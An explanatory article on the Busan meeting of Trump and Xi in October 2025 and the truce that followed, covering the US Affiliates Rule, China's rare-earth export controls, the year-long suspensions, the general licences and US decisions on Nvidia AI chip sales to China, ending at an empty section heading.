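# The Trump–Xi meeting in Busan and the US–China export-control truce

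## The two export controls that led to the meeting

On 30 October 2025, US President Donald Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, around the time of the summit of APEC, the Asia-Pacific economic forum. In the previous month, each government had introduced an export control that hurt the other. An export control requires companies to get a government licence before sending certain goods or technical knowledge abroad. The United States had extended its export blacklist to firms owned by blacklisted companies, and China had announced licensing rules for rare earths that also applied to factories in other countries. The two governments agreed to delay both measures for a year, as Bloomberg's *US Delays 50% Sanctions Rule for China's Rare-Earth Reprieve* (2025) reported on the day of the meeting.

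### Chips, the Entity List and rare earths

Since October 2022, the United States has tried to keep the most advanced AI chips, and the machines that make them, out of China. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces these export controls. According to GAO, Congress's auditor, BIS issued three rules on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment in October 2022 and October 2023. *Where the Chips Fall*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how the controls targeted first the chips needed for frontier AI, then the software and machinery for making them, and then the components of that machinery. In December 2024, the Biden administration extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips depend on, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*.

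Those rules cover China as a whole, whereas BIS's Entity List names individual foreign organisations. Nobody may send them controlled US goods or technology without a licence, which BIS usually refuses. BIS created the list in 1997 in response to concerns about nuclear proliferation and later widened it to any organisation that it has reasonable cause to consider a risk to US national security or foreign policy. A committee drawn from several departments can add an organisation by majority vote but must agree unanimously to remove one. The list includes Huawei, the main Chinese maker of AI chips.

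China's leverage comes from rare earths, a group of 17 metallic elements that are fairly plentiful in the ground but hard to separate from one another. Permanent magnets account for about 95% of rare-earth consumption by value, according to *Rare earth elements have rapidly moved to the forefront*, from the International Energy Agency (IEA). The strongest common type consists mainly of neodymium, iron and boron, often with a little dysprosium or terbium to improve performance. These magnets go into electric cars, wind turbines, weapons and data centres. Chip factories also need rare earths. According to the newsletter Geopolitechs, dysprosium keeps magnets in lithography machines working at high temperature, and yttrium compounds line the chambers of etching machines. In 2024 China mined 60% of the world's magnet rare earths, refined 91% and made 94% of the permanent magnets. Its refining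 share fell to 85% in 2025, according to IEA figures reported by Reuters.

On 4 April 2025, during that spring's tariff war, China introduced the April controls, which required export licences for seven rare earths (samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium) and related magnets. Shipments fell sharply in April and May, and some carmakers in the United States and Europe temporarily cut production or closed plants. The IEA's *With new export controls on critical minerals, supply concentration risks become reality* (2025) found that even after trade recovered, prices in Europe were up to six times those in China.

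The two governments then eased tensions in a series of talks. In Geneva in May, they suspended tariffs of more than 100% on each other's goods for 90 days, and they later renewed the pause. Further rounds followed in London, Stockholm and Madrid. At the Madrid talks in mid-September, both sides "appeared to agree on avoiding further escalation", according to the Egmont Institute's *Hall of Mirrors*, and made progress on the sale of TikTok's American business. Trump and Xi spoke by phone on 19 September. According to the account published by China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM), Xi asked the United States to avoid unilateral trade restrictions that could undo the results of the talks.

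### The Affiliates Rule

On 29 September, ten days after the call, BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, also called the 50% rule. It took effect the same day, without the usual public comment.

Until then, BIS had applied a "legally distinct" standard. Restrictions on a listed company covered its branch offices, even those trading under another name, because they were legally part of the company, but did not cover legally separate subsidiaries unless BIS listed them too. A listed company could therefore set up a new company and order through it, and BIS then had to find the new company and publish another rule to list it. BIS gave this cycle as its main reason for the change when it published the new rule in the Federal Register.

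Under the new ownership test, any foreign company carries the same restrictions as its listed owners if their combined stake, held directly or through other companies, is 50% or more. BIS took the threshold from the US Treasury, which had long used it for financial sanctions.

BIS illustrated this with an example in which companies A and B are on the Entity List and company C is not. A owns 35% of C and B owns 15%, so C falls under the rule because their combined stake is 50%. A's suppliers need a licence for everything subject to US export rules, and BIS presumes it will refuse. B's suppliers need one for a narrower set of goods, and BIS reviews their applications case by case. A's stricter terms apply to C, and would do so even if A held 15% and B held 35%.

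C in turn owns 50% of D, so D falls under the rule as well. Once C has met the test, it counts as a restricted owner in its own right, and BIS counts its whole 50% stake in D. BIS does not multiply stakes down the chain, which would give A 17.5% of D (35% × 50%) and B 7.5% (15% × 50%), for a total of 25%, half the threshold. The rule would also cover any company of which D owned half. If A had held 34% of C instead, A and B's combined stake in C would have been 49%, and neither C nor D would have come under the restrictions automatically.

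Even then a supplier could not simply ship, because BIS treats a large minority stake or shared board members as a warning sign that calls for further checks. The rule also gives exporters an "affirmative duty" to establish who owns the other parties to a sale. An exporter who knows that a listed firm has a stake, but cannot find out how large it is, must settle the question, apply for a licence or find an exception before shipping. Liability is strict, so a seller who supplies D in good faith still breaks the rule. Checking the government's screening list is no longer enough, because C and D do not appear on it.

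It is hard to say how many firms this affected. BIS expected the Entity List part of the change to bring in about 170 extra licence applications a year, while Beijing said thousands of Chinese companies were affected. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, also put the number of affected firms in the thousands. These figures could all be right, because a supplier that expects a refusal may drop the customer instead of applying. A temporary general licence, a standing permission for many shipments, allowed some dealings with newly restricted affiliates to continue until 28 November.

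### The October controls

Geopolitechs reports that MOFCOM condemned the rule within about an hour and promised "necessary measures". China announced these in six notices on 9 October, after its National Day holiday.

| Notice | What it controls | Planned start |
|---|---|---|
| 55 | Synthetic diamond and other superhard materials, with some production equipment | 8 November |
| 56 | Equipment and raw materials for producing rare earths and magnets | 8 November |
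| 57 | Five more rare earths: holmium, erbium, thulium, europium and ytterbium | 8 November |
| 58 | High-performance lithium-ion batteries, battery materials and the means of making them | 8 November |
| 61 | Rare-earth items traded or made outside China | 9 October for goods of Chinese origin, 1 December for goods made abroad |
| 62 | Technology for mining, refining and recycling rare earths and making magnets | 9 October |

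Holmium mattered because many magnet makers had been working since April to substitute it for the elements already under control, according to the IEA. Notice 57 removed that option by restricting holmium too. Notice 61 drew most of the attention because it required companies outside China to get Beijing's permission to sell their own products to third countries.

The best-known provision of MOFCOM's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), in the English translation from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), requires a licence for certain foreign-made items if Chinese rare earths make up 0.1% or more of their value. The annex limits these items to samarium-cobalt magnets, neodymium magnets that contain dysprosium or terbium, parts and modules containing such magnets, and sputtering targets, the pieces of metal from which chipmakers deposit thin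 films. Only the seven rare earths controlled in April count towards the 0.1%, as metals and in some cases as alloys or oxides. Neodymium, the main rare earth in most of these magnets, is not among them.

Suppose a Japanese factory sells an electric motor for $400, and its magnets contain Chinese neodymium worth $3 and Chinese dysprosium worth 60 cents. Only the dysprosium counts toward the 0.1% threshold, which is 40 cents for this motor. The dysprosium makes up 0.15% of the motor's value, so the factory would need a licence from MOFCOM to ship the motor to Mexico. With 30 cents' worth of dysprosium, the share would be 0.075% and the motor would stay below the threshold, however much neodymium it contained.

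It is less clear whether the threshold would have applied to a finished car containing the motor. The annex goes no further than parts, components and modules. But MOFCOM attached a model declaration for sellers to give their customers, and its wording extends the licence requirement to any product usable on its own if controlled content exceeds 0.1% of its value.

Another clause, which has no value threshold, covers listed items made abroad with Chinese technology for mining, separating, smelting or recycling rare earths or for making magnets. The CSET translation also requires the items to use Chinese rare earths, but the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) and Geopolitechs read the clause as requiring only the Chinese technology, which would make it much broader.

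Under Notice 61, MOFCOM would in principle refuse licences for foreign military users and for parties on China's control and watch lists, including subsidiaries in which a listed parent holds 50% or more. It would decide case by case on rare earths for developing or producing logic chips at 14 nanometres or below, memory chips with 256 or more layers, or the equipment and materials to make such chips, and on rare earths for research on AI with potential military uses. The 14-nanometre generation is about a decade old, so the logic-chip category includes every leading AI processor. Case-by-case review is milder than refusal, but it would have let Beijing approve or block individual shipments of inputs for the factories that supply the world's AI data centres. The IEA later estimated that full implementation would put $6.5 trillion a year of production outside China at risk, which is a measure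 of exposure rather than a forecast of losses.

Much of this followed American models, as a side-by-side comparison by Geopolitechs shows. The 0.1% threshold corresponds to the US "de minimis" rule, which covers foreign-made products once controlled American content exceeds a set share of their value. The technology clause corresponds to the US foreign direct product rule, which covers goods made abroad with American technology. The chip thresholds are nearly the same as those BIS applies to China. Notice 62 forbids Chinese citizens to help foreign rare-earth producers without a licence, much as the United States had barred its citizens from supporting advanced chipmaking in China. China's 50% rule resembles the Affiliates Rule, then ten days old, though the notice has no wording on combining the stakes of several listed owners. Mayer Brown saw one large difference in that the Chinese controls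 covered a wide range of commercial goods regardless of their national security applications.

### Who broke the earlier calm

MOFCOM did not at first present the October controls as retaliation. On 9 October its spokesperson said that foreign organisations had been passing Chinese rare earths on to military users, and promised licences for compliant trade (SMM, *The Scope of Rare Earth Items Subject to This Round of Controls*, 2025). Three days later MOFCOM repeated that defence and objected that, in the 20 days after the Madrid talks, the United States had put more Chinese organisations on its lists, extended its controls to thousands of companies through the Affiliates Rule and pressed ahead with port fees on Chinese ships. It called the American complaints a "double standard" because some US de minimis thresholds are as low as 0%.

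Beijing's case rests on an understanding that neither government published. Trivium China (2025), a research firm, describes it as a bargain in which China would speed up rare-earth shipments and the United States would hold back planned trade measures. According to Trivium, American officials saw the Affiliates Rule as a small adjustment to existing policy, while the Chinese side saw it as the worst of several broken promises. In posts on 16 October, which Trivium China (2025) summarised, MOFCOM also cited Dutch court records in the dispute over Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands, as proof that the rule had already harmed Chinese companies abroad.

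The US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, and the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, responded at a press conference on 15 October. Buyside Digest's *Bessent Floats Longer Tariff Truce for China Rare Earth Delay* carries a transcript. Greer denied that the United States had broken a "non-existent agreement" on export controls. He argued that the actual agreement was the published one from Geneva, under which the United States would keep its tariffs down and China would approve rare-earth licences quickly. "We have complied," he said. "They have not." He added that China's worldwide controls were "not proportional retaliation" for measures aimed at particular firms. Bessent said that American carmakers had reported a slowdown in magnet deliveries the week before, which Chinese officials had blamed on the holiday.

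Greer's point about scale is strong, although he overstated it. He said that a phone made in South Korea would need Chinese approval for sale in Australia because its chips might contain rare earths. The annex to Notice 61 lists no chips; a phone would more plausibly have come under the notice because of the small magnets in its speakers, if finished goods counted at all. The timing, however, supports Beijing's account. Xi had asked for restraint on 19 September, and BIS issued a sweeping rule ten days later. But the Affiliates Rule does not easily explain the content of China's response. China had created the legal basis for controlling foreign-made goods in October 2024, and six detailed notices are a lot to draft in ten days. Ren Yi, a Chinese commentator whom Geopolitechs quotes, wrote that a government cannot build such a system overnight and must have it ready before the need arises.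 The rule probably influenced the timing of China's controls more than their content.

The two governments disagreed about whether China had given warning of its new export controls. Greer said "we were not notified" and that Beijing had put off a telephone call, according to Maritime Professional's *USTR and China Yet to Discuss New Export Controls by Phone* (2025). MOFCOM replied that it had told the American side beforehand through the two countries' export-control dialogue, according to Xinhua's *China's commerce ministry urges U.S. to show sincerity in trade talks* (2025).

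### The tariff threat and the road to Kuala Lumpur

On 10 October, the day after China issued its notices, Trump threatened to cancel his meeting with Xi, and hours later he announced an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods from 1 November, along with US export controls on "any and all critical software", according to Bloomberg's *Trump Announces Additional 100% China Tariff, Tech Controls* (2025). He called the Chinese controls "shocking" and "out of the blue", as OPB's *Trump threatens tech export limits, new 100% tariff on Chinese imports* (2025) reported. In his post, he said they would start on 1 November and cover "virtually every product they make", but neither claim matches the notices.

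MOFCOM answered that China did not want a trade war but was not afraid of one. Both governments remained open to negotiation. At the 15 October press conference, Bessent said that Trump still expected to see Xi in South Korea, and Greer said that Washington had drafted the tariff papers but expected China not to go through with its system. The existing pause on tariffs was due to run out in November. A reporter asked whether a Chinese delay of six months or a year would be enough to hold off the new tariff. Bessent replied that, in return for a delay, the United States could perhaps agree to a longer pause than the usual 90 days. Bloomberg's *Bessent Floats Longer-Term China Truce After Rare Earths Gambit* (2025) treated this offer as the main news of the day.

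A video call between Bessent, Greer and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, led to a new round of talks. MOFCOM announced that He Lifeng would take a delegation to Malaysia from 24 to 27 October. The negotiators met in Kuala Lumpur a week before the tariff deadline, and the two presidents were due in South Korea within that week.

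## What the two governments agreed in Busan

The negotiators had settled most of the terms in Kuala Lumpur before the presidents met. Xi said in his opening remarks that the two trade teams had reached a "basic consensus" there, and that this had made the meeting possible. Bessent later told Fox Business that Xi had begun by proposing that the leaders endorse the consensus. Both accounts appear in Geopolitechs' *Trump-Xi meeting (analysis, transcripts, readouts, statements)*.

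Trump and Xi met on the morning of 30 October in a reception building at Gimhae Airport's air force base and talked for about an hour and forty minutes, according to Asia Business Daily's *President Xi Heads to Gyeongju* (2025). It was their first meeting since 2019. Secretary of State Marco Rubio, Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sat with Trump. Xi brought Foreign Minister Wang Yi, Commerce Minister Wang Wentao and He Lifeng, as The Star's *Trump and Xi wrap up Busan talks with no clear outcome* (2025) reported. Geopolitechs estimated that translation left less than an hour of conversation. The leaders held no press conference afterwards.

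Bessent expected the two sides to exchange signatures as early as the following week. But the governments released no joint text, as the law firm Morrison Foerster noted in *United States and China Reach Trade Agreement* (2025), so the terms have to come from four separate documents:

- Trump and Greer answered questions on the flight home, and Senate Democrats published the transcript as *President Trump Speaks to Reporters on Board Air Force One, 10.30.25* (2025).
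- The Chinese foreign ministry's readout, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Donald J. Trump in Busan* (2025), has no export-control terms at all. In it, Xi urges the trade teams to "work out and finalize the follow-up steps".
- MOFCOM listed the outcomes in *MOFCOM Spokesperson's Remarks on the Outcomes of China-U.S. Economic and Trade Consultations*.
- On 1 November the White House published a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), with ten Chinese commitments and four American ones.

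The last two contain nearly all the detail.

| Matter | White House fact sheet | MOFCOM statement |
|---|---|---|
| Affiliates Rule | The United States suspends it for a year from 10 November 2025 | The same |
| October controls | China suspends them worldwide | China suspends them for a year and will "study and refine specific plans" |
| Earlier Chinese mineral controls | China issues general licences that amount to their "de facto removal" | Nothing |
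| Tariffs | The US fentanyl tariff falls by 10 points and higher "reciprocal" tariffs stay on hold for a year; China suspends all its retaliatory tariffs since 4 March | The same American steps; China makes "corresponding adjustments" |
| Port fees and shipping | The United States suspends its measures for a year; China removes its countermeasures | Both sides suspend their measures for a year |
| Soybeans | China buys at least 12 million tonnes in the last two months of 2025 and 25 million a year from 2026 to 2028 | More farm trade, without figures |
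| Nexperia | China helps its Chinese plants resume shipments | "Individual cases" involving companies, without names |
| Chinese investigations of US chip firms | China ends them | Nothing specific |
| TikTok and investment | Nothing | China will settle the TikTok issues; the United States made "positive commitments" on investment |

Trump cut the fentanyl tariff, which he had imposed over Chinese chemicals used to make the drug, from 20% to 10%. By his figures, the overall US tariff on Chinese goods fell from 57% to 47%. China's tariff cuts were smaller than the White House had announced. In notices issued on 5 November, Beijing ended its extra duties on American farm goods from 10 November but kept a 10% duty on all American products, according to Morrison Foerster. Beijing also confirmed steps to restart Nexperia's exports but denied that they were connected to the talks with the US, as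 Kalwasiński (2025) noted in *The Trump–Xi meeting*.

### The exchange of export controls

On the plane, Trump said of rare earths that the "roadblock is gone now" and called the arrangement a one-year deal that the two sides would "very routinely" extend. He did not mention what the United States had given in return. Asked about the Affiliates Rule in the Fox interview, Bessent said that Washington would put it on hold for a year in exchange for China's pause on rare-earth licensing. MOFCOM also presented the two suspensions as parts of one exchange. Neither government listed any change to US limits on AI chips among the terms.

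The agreement between the two governments also affected companies in other countries. Bessent explained that a Chinese suspension for American buyers alone would have done little good, because American supply chains are too closely tied to those of Europe, Japan, South Korea and India. A factory in Japan that buys Chinese holmium was therefore spared the new licence requirement, just like one in Ohio. The Affiliates Rule applied to companies of any nationality, and Thompson Hine's *White House Announces One-Year Suspension of the BIS "Affiliates Rule"* (2025) pointed out that its suspension also went beyond China.

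In a commentary translated by Geopolitechs, Cui Fan, a Chinese trade scholar with close ties to official policy circles, wrote that the pairing suggested Washington now saw the October controls as a response to the Affiliates Rule rather than an escalation. Two weeks before the summit, he had suggested that China could withdraw its own 50% rule and its controls on foreign-made goods if both sides gave up such rules. The exchange came close to that proposal, but it does not mean that Washington accepted Beijing's account of who started the dispute.

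### How much China promised

The American and Chinese accounts differ most on the controls that China introduced before October. In its fact sheet, the White House claimed that China would "effectively eliminate" its "current and proposed export controls" on rare earths and other critical minerals. China would do this by issuing general licences for rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite to benefit American users and their suppliers around the world. The White House equated these licences with the removal of every control China had imposed since 2023, which would include the April controls. MOFCOM promised only to suspend the measures of 9 October. Cui wrote that the April controls would stay, though he thought Beijing should make them easier to comply with.

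American officials were not consistent either. On the plane, Greer described the narrower bargain, in which China would not impose the controls "that they proposed". On 16 November, Bessent said that magnets would flow freely "as they did before April 4" (Yang, 2025, *US Aims for Thanksgiving Deadline for China Rare Earths Deal*). Sun reported in the South China Morning Post that Bessent said in the same interview that the two governments would "hopefully" complete a rare-earth deal by Thanksgiving, 27 November. If negotiators were still working on the rare-earth terms in mid-November, the fact sheet of 1 November described what Washington expected rather than a finished agreement.

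China itself was working on the general licences. In early November, Reuters reported in *China starts work on easing rare earth export rules* that MOFCOM had told some exporters about new streamlined permits and the documents they would need. Industry insiders said the permits would probably allow larger volumes and last a year, but would not end the April controls. Users with links to defence would probably find them harder to get.

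### The suspensions become law

China acted first, on 7 November, when MOFCOM and the customs administration issued Notice 70 (2025), a single sentence suspending all six October notices from that day until 10 November 2026. Notices 55 to 58 had not yet taken effect, but Notice 62 and part of Notice 61 had been in force for about four weeks.

Two days later, MOFCOM went beyond its published summary of the deal. Its Notice 72 (2025) suspended the second clause of Notice 46, issued in December 2024, until 27 November 2026. Under that clause, MOFCOM would in principle refuse to license exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to any buyer in the United States, and would examine graphite shipments more strictly. The suspension did not cover the first clause, which bans exports of dual-use goods, meaning those with both civilian and military uses, to American military users.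 According to Clark Hill's *China Hits "Pause" on Rare-Earth Export Controls*, exports of the materials in the second clause went back to China's standard licensing. An American chipmaker's supplier still needed a licence for gallium, but could again apply with some hope of success.

China also eased its own blacklists. According to Morrison Foerster, China removed 15 American organisations from its export control list and suspended the measures against 16 more for a year. It made similar changes to its separate list of "unreliable" foreign companies.

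BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule on 10 November, six weeks after issuing it. Its order, *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025), withdrew all of the rule's changes until 9 November 2026, which BIS expected to result in 245 fewer licence applications. The same order restores them indefinitely the next day, without any new decision, unless BIS intervenes. Transport Topics' *US Pauses Crackdown on Blacklisted Chinese Firms* warned that this risked fresh tension with Beijing unless there was another pause. MOFCOM welcomed the order as "an important step" and said that the two countries would keep discussing what should follow the suspension, according to Xinhua's *China says U.S. pause on 50-percent ownership rule is important step* (2025).

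Both governments kept many controls in force, and the law firm Pillsbury (2025) described the suspensions as "a conditional pause, not a full rollback". The United States kept the Entity List itself and its controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. China kept the April controls, the ban on dual-use exports to the American military, and its 2025 controls on tungsten, tellurium, bismuth, molybdenum and indium (Pillsbury, 2025).

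### The licences that China issued

The first general licences came in early December. Reuters' *China issues new rare earth export licences* cited a source who said that the magnet maker JL Mag had received them for nearly all its clients, and that Ningbo Yunsheng and Beijing Zhong Ke San Huan had them for some of theirs. All three sell to carmakers. On 10 December, Ford said that its Chinese rare-earth supplier was among the first recipients, according to Caixin's *China Eases Rare Earth Curbs With First Export Licenses* (2025). The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that European firms had also begun to benefit, according to Bloomberg's *China Starts Granting General Licenses for Rare Earths, EU Says* (2025). MOFCOM confirmed on 18 December that it had approved "a number of" applications. It did not give the number or the terms, as Ji and Wong noted in *China confirms issuing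 of first general licences for rare earth exports*.

These general licences are narrower than the White House's phrase "de facto removal" implies. A Chinese exporter must apply for each one, which covers its shipments to a particular customer for a year. For example, a magnet maker in Ningbo that ships to a carmaker in Michigan every month would need one general licence a year instead of the 12 licences required under the April controls. To supply a German carmaker as well, it would need a second general licence or have to keep applying for each shipment. At first only large Chinese companies were eligible, according to Reuters, and the new permits supplemented the old system. MOFCOM could still decide which exporters and customers qualified.

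Chinese magnet exports had recovered well before this. They reached 5,473 tonnes in October 2025, 15.8% more than a year earlier, according to a Caixin timeline. Nearly all of October had passed before the summit, so MOFCOM could evidently let large volumes through under the April controls when it chose to. How it handled applications therefore mattered at least as much as the type of licence.

Some buyers still struggled to get rare earths. The US-China Business Council, which represents American companies in China, surveyed its members in February and March 2026 and found some rare earths "nearly unobtainable", as Martina (2026) reported in *US business group says some critical minerals are 'nearly unobtainable' from China*. Of 38 affected companies, 29% were moving to suppliers outside China, and another 47% were looking for alternatives but had found no viable ones. The council's president,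 Sean Stein, said the hardest materials to get included yttrium and samarium-cobalt magnets, which aerospace and defence companies use at high temperatures. The April controls cover both. The sample is small and includes only affected firms, so it does not measure how common shortages were, but the findings are hard to reconcile with the White House's claim that the controls had in effect ended.

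### The argument over the trade

American critics objected mainly to Washington's use of export controls as a concession. Christopher Padilla, an export-control official under George W. Bush, said that when Beijing raised such controls, past administrations routinely replied that they were a national security matter and had no place in trade talks. "Export controls have now become a tradable item in the relationship," he told the New York Times in *In China Truce on Tariffs and Rare Earths*. In the Brookings Institution's collection *What happened when Trump met Xi* (2025), Jonathan Czin called this "a pernicious precedent", and Kari Heerman wrote that security measures had become negotiable in a commercial context. Four Democratic senators made the same criticism in a letter to Trump published by Senator Ron Wyden's office, and added that the suspension would make it harder to stop American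 chips from being diverted to firms with ties to the Chinese state.

Wirescreen, a data company, estimated that the suspended rule had raised the number of China-related parties under Entity List restrictions from about 1,300 to more than 20,000, according to the New York Times article. Officials in the Treasury and elsewhere were surprised by the effect, according to the same article, because the Commerce Department had presented the change to them as closing a loophole. Padilla thought the loophole needed closing, but some technology executives considered the ownership checks onerous or impossible, and Stein called the pause "especially welcome news".

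The Trump administration had mixed export controls with trade before Busan. In the spring of 2025, it restricted exports of chip-design software and jet-engine parts to bring China back to the negotiating table, as Transport Topics' *Export Controls Now on the Table in China Trade Talks* reported that June. It had adopted those measures largely as bargaining tools. Suspending the Affiliates Rule in exchange for minerals went further, because BIS had justified that rule as a repair to the Entity List.

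Defenders of the exchange argued that Washington had little choice. China's controls threatened the production of cars, aircraft, munitions and chips, and the United States had no quick substitute for Chinese refining. On this view, the pause gave the United States time to find other supplies. Bessent told the Financial Times after the summit that the country would secure alternative supplies within "12 to 24 months", and that China had "made a real mistake" by alerting everyone to the danger. But the suspension was for 12 months, the shortest time in his range. Stein thought in 2026 that the United States would struggle to solve its supply problems within three years.

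China gained time too. Ryan Hass, in the Brookings collection, wrote that both leaders believed time was on their side, and that Xi wanted to use it to make China more self-reliant in technology. Czin argued that Beijing would use the year to build the bureaucracy to run its new controls, and that the pause would end around the US midterm elections, when the deal's collapse would hurt Trump most.

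Judgements of who came out ahead depend partly on the starting date. The German Marshall Fund's *The Trump-Xi Summit* (2025) concluded that the deal restored the position of early September, before either new control existed. Czin measured from January, when China was buying American soybeans and had no licensing system for rare earths, and found the United States worse off. Both descriptions are accurate, because the truce suspended the October controls but left the April ones in place. The fund expected Beijing to conclude that escalation had worked. Kyle Chan, another contributor to the Brookings collection, agreed, noting that rare-earth controls had now worked for China twice.

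Geopolitechs compared the result to nuclear deterrence, in which each side holds back because the other can do it serious harm. China needs American semiconductor technology, the United States needs Chinese minerals, and in October each had felt the effects of losing access. Bessent likewise spoke of an "equilibrium". Patricia Kim of Brookings agreed that each country had a chokehold on the other but expected only a fragile ceasefire, with both racing to reduce their dependence. Susan Thornton, a former American diplomat, was more hopeful. She thought critics who had declared China the winner overlooked the importance of the planned series of high-level meetings, which gave both governments a reason to keep relations steady.

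Unlike an arms-control treaty, the truce had no agreed text against which either side could check the other's conduct. Kalwasiński thought it could fail in two ways. China might issue licences slowly or selectively and provoke Trump, or Washington might introduce another measure like the Affiliates Rule, which Beijing would probably treat as a violation.

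## Whether Nvidia's chips were discussed, and what followed

Trump and Xi discussed chips in Busan, but by the American account they did not discuss Blackwell, then the newest generation of Nvidia's AI chips. The day before the meeting, Trump called Blackwell "super-duper" and said he might bring it up with Xi. Hunnicutt and Baptista of Reuters wrote that such comments had probably helped Nvidia become the first company worth $5 trillion. On the flight home, a reporter asked Trump whether he would authorise exports of downgraded Blackwell chips. "Not the Blackwell," he replied, according to a transcript that Senate Democrats published.

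Trump was vague about what he and Xi had discussed. He said that China would talk to Nvidia "and others about taking chips", that he had told Xi this was "really between you and NVIDIA", and that Washington was a kind of "arbitrator or the referee". Greer said that the Blackwell chips "weren't discussed" and that the American side had concentrated on China's rare-earth controls. Washington is more than a referee, because Nvidia needs a licence from BIS to ship a controlled chip to China, even if it has agreed a sale with a buyer there.

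The Chinese statements neither confirm nor contradict this account because, like the White House fact sheet, they do not mention AI-chip sales.

Trump's advisers may have kept Blackwell off the agenda. The Wall Street Journal reported on 3 November 2025 that Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had lobbied for sales of the chips to China, and that Trump had wanted to raise them with Xi until Rubio, Greer and Lutnick advised against it. This account fits the change in Trump's remarks between 29 and 30 October, but it comes from current and former officials whom the newspaper did not name. In an interview broadcast on 2 November, Trump told CBS that the United States would keep Nvidia's most advanced chips for itself.

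### Why it mattered which chip

The chip that Nvidia could sell in China at the time was the H20, which it had designed to stay under the performance limits BIS set in October 2023. In April 2025 the Trump administration required a licence for it anyway, which stopped sales, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge. In July the administration said it would grant licences after all. In August Trump confirmed an unusual condition, that Nvidia would give the government 15% of its H20 revenue from China.

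By then Beijing had turned against the H20. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia at the end of July over alleged "backdoors" in the chip, which Nvidia denied, and officials urged Chinese companies to avoid it. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Says Nvidia Chip Talks With Xi Didn't Cover Blackwell* (2025) reported that Beijing was still discouraging purchases of approved chips when the presidents met. That week, Huang said Nvidia had not applied for licences for its newest chips because the Chinese had made clear that "they don't want Nvidia to be there right now". Nvidia's H20 sales were about $50 million in the quarter that ended just before the summit, a trivial sum for the company.

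A reduced Blackwell chip would have been a very different offer. Reuters reported in August 2025 that Nvidia was developing one for China, the B30A, with about half the computing power of its B300.

BIS compares chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, BIS uses the highest result. The H20 performs 296 trillion eight-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 296 × 8 = 2,368. The other figures in the table are based on Nvidia's specifications, except those for the B30A, which are half those of the B300.

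| Chip | Generation | Eight-bit operations per second | TPP | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | Hopper | 296 trillion | 2,368 | 4.0 terabytes per second |
| H200 | Hopper | 1,979 trillion | 15,832 | 4.8 terabytes per second |
| B30A (planned) | Blackwell | about 2,250 trillion | about 30,000 | about 4 terabytes per second |
| B300 | Blackwell | about 4,500 trillion | about 60,000 | 8 terabytes per second |

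By total processing performance (TPP), the H200 is 6.7 times as powerful as the H20, and the B30A would be nearly 13 times as powerful as the H20. The B30A, a Blackwell chip, would get its highest TPP from four-bit arithmetic, which developers use mainly to run finished models and which the H200, a Hopper chip, doesn't support. In eight-bit arithmetic, the B30A would be only about 14% faster than the H200.

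Memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can fetch data, varies much less. It often limits how fast a model can produce text, so the H20 is better at running models than its TPP suggests, though it is poor at training them. Halving a Blackwell chip would also have done little to restrict a customer with the money and electricity to use two B30As in place of one B300.

### The H200 decision

On 8 December 2025, less than six weeks after Busan, Trump announced on social media that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China if the US government received 25% of the proceeds. He excluded Blackwell and its successor, Rubin. He also wrote that he had informed Xi, who had "responded positively".

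Of the later decisions on chips, the H200 decision is the most likely to have started in Busan, where Trump had said that China would talk to Nvidia about buying. But he named no Chinese concession in return. The suspension of the Affiliates Rule is much easier to trace to Busan, because both governments announced it as a term of the truce. The public record supports, at most, the conclusion that calmer relations after Busan made the H200 decision easier.

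BIS turned the announcement into policy in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published on 15 January. It had previously applied a presumption of denial to licence applications for exporting such chips to China and Macau. It now reviews applications case by case if a chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6.5 terabytes per second. The H200 is under both limits, but the B30A would exceed the TPP limit.

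An exporter also has to meet several conditions:

- The chip must already be on sale in the United States, and exports to China must not delay American orders or take manufacturing capacity away from them.
- Shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half the volume that American customers have bought for use in the United States. If they had bought 600,000 H200s, Nvidia could send China at most 300,000.
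- An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips.
- The buyer must screen its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote use, and may not put the chips to military or intelligence use.

The testing requirement also helps the government collect its 25%. The US constitution forbids taxes on exports, but Nvidia's chips come from Taiwan and have to enter the United States for the tests. On 14 January Trump imposed a 25% import tariff on chips of this kind, exempting those that stay in the country for uses such as data centres.

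### What China bought

Even after the US permitted the sales, it was unclear whether Beijing would let the chips in. Reuters reported in mid-January that Chinese authorities had told customs agents the H200 was not permitted. About two weeks later it reported that Beijing had approved a first batch of several hundred thousand for large internet companies. Both reports relied on unnamed sources. In late February Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, said the company had not yet earned any revenue from the H200 in China and did not know whether Beijing would allow imports.

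Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips to China in the quarter to 25 October 2026 and then stopped shipping them, Betz (2026) reported in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*. Kress announced the halt on 17 November and said the company's forecast included no such sales, according to Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026), whose headline identifies the chips as H200s. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) reported that she was by then interim chief executive, because Huang had stepped down since the previous results.

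At $25,000 to $35,000 each, a plausible price range for the H200, $2.4 billion would have bought about 70,000 to 95,000 chips, or fewer if Nvidia sold some as part of complete servers. That is well below the batch that Reuters said Beijing had approved in January. The $2.4 billion was also only about 2% of the $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue that Nvidia reported for the quarter.

### The rule of 16 November 2026

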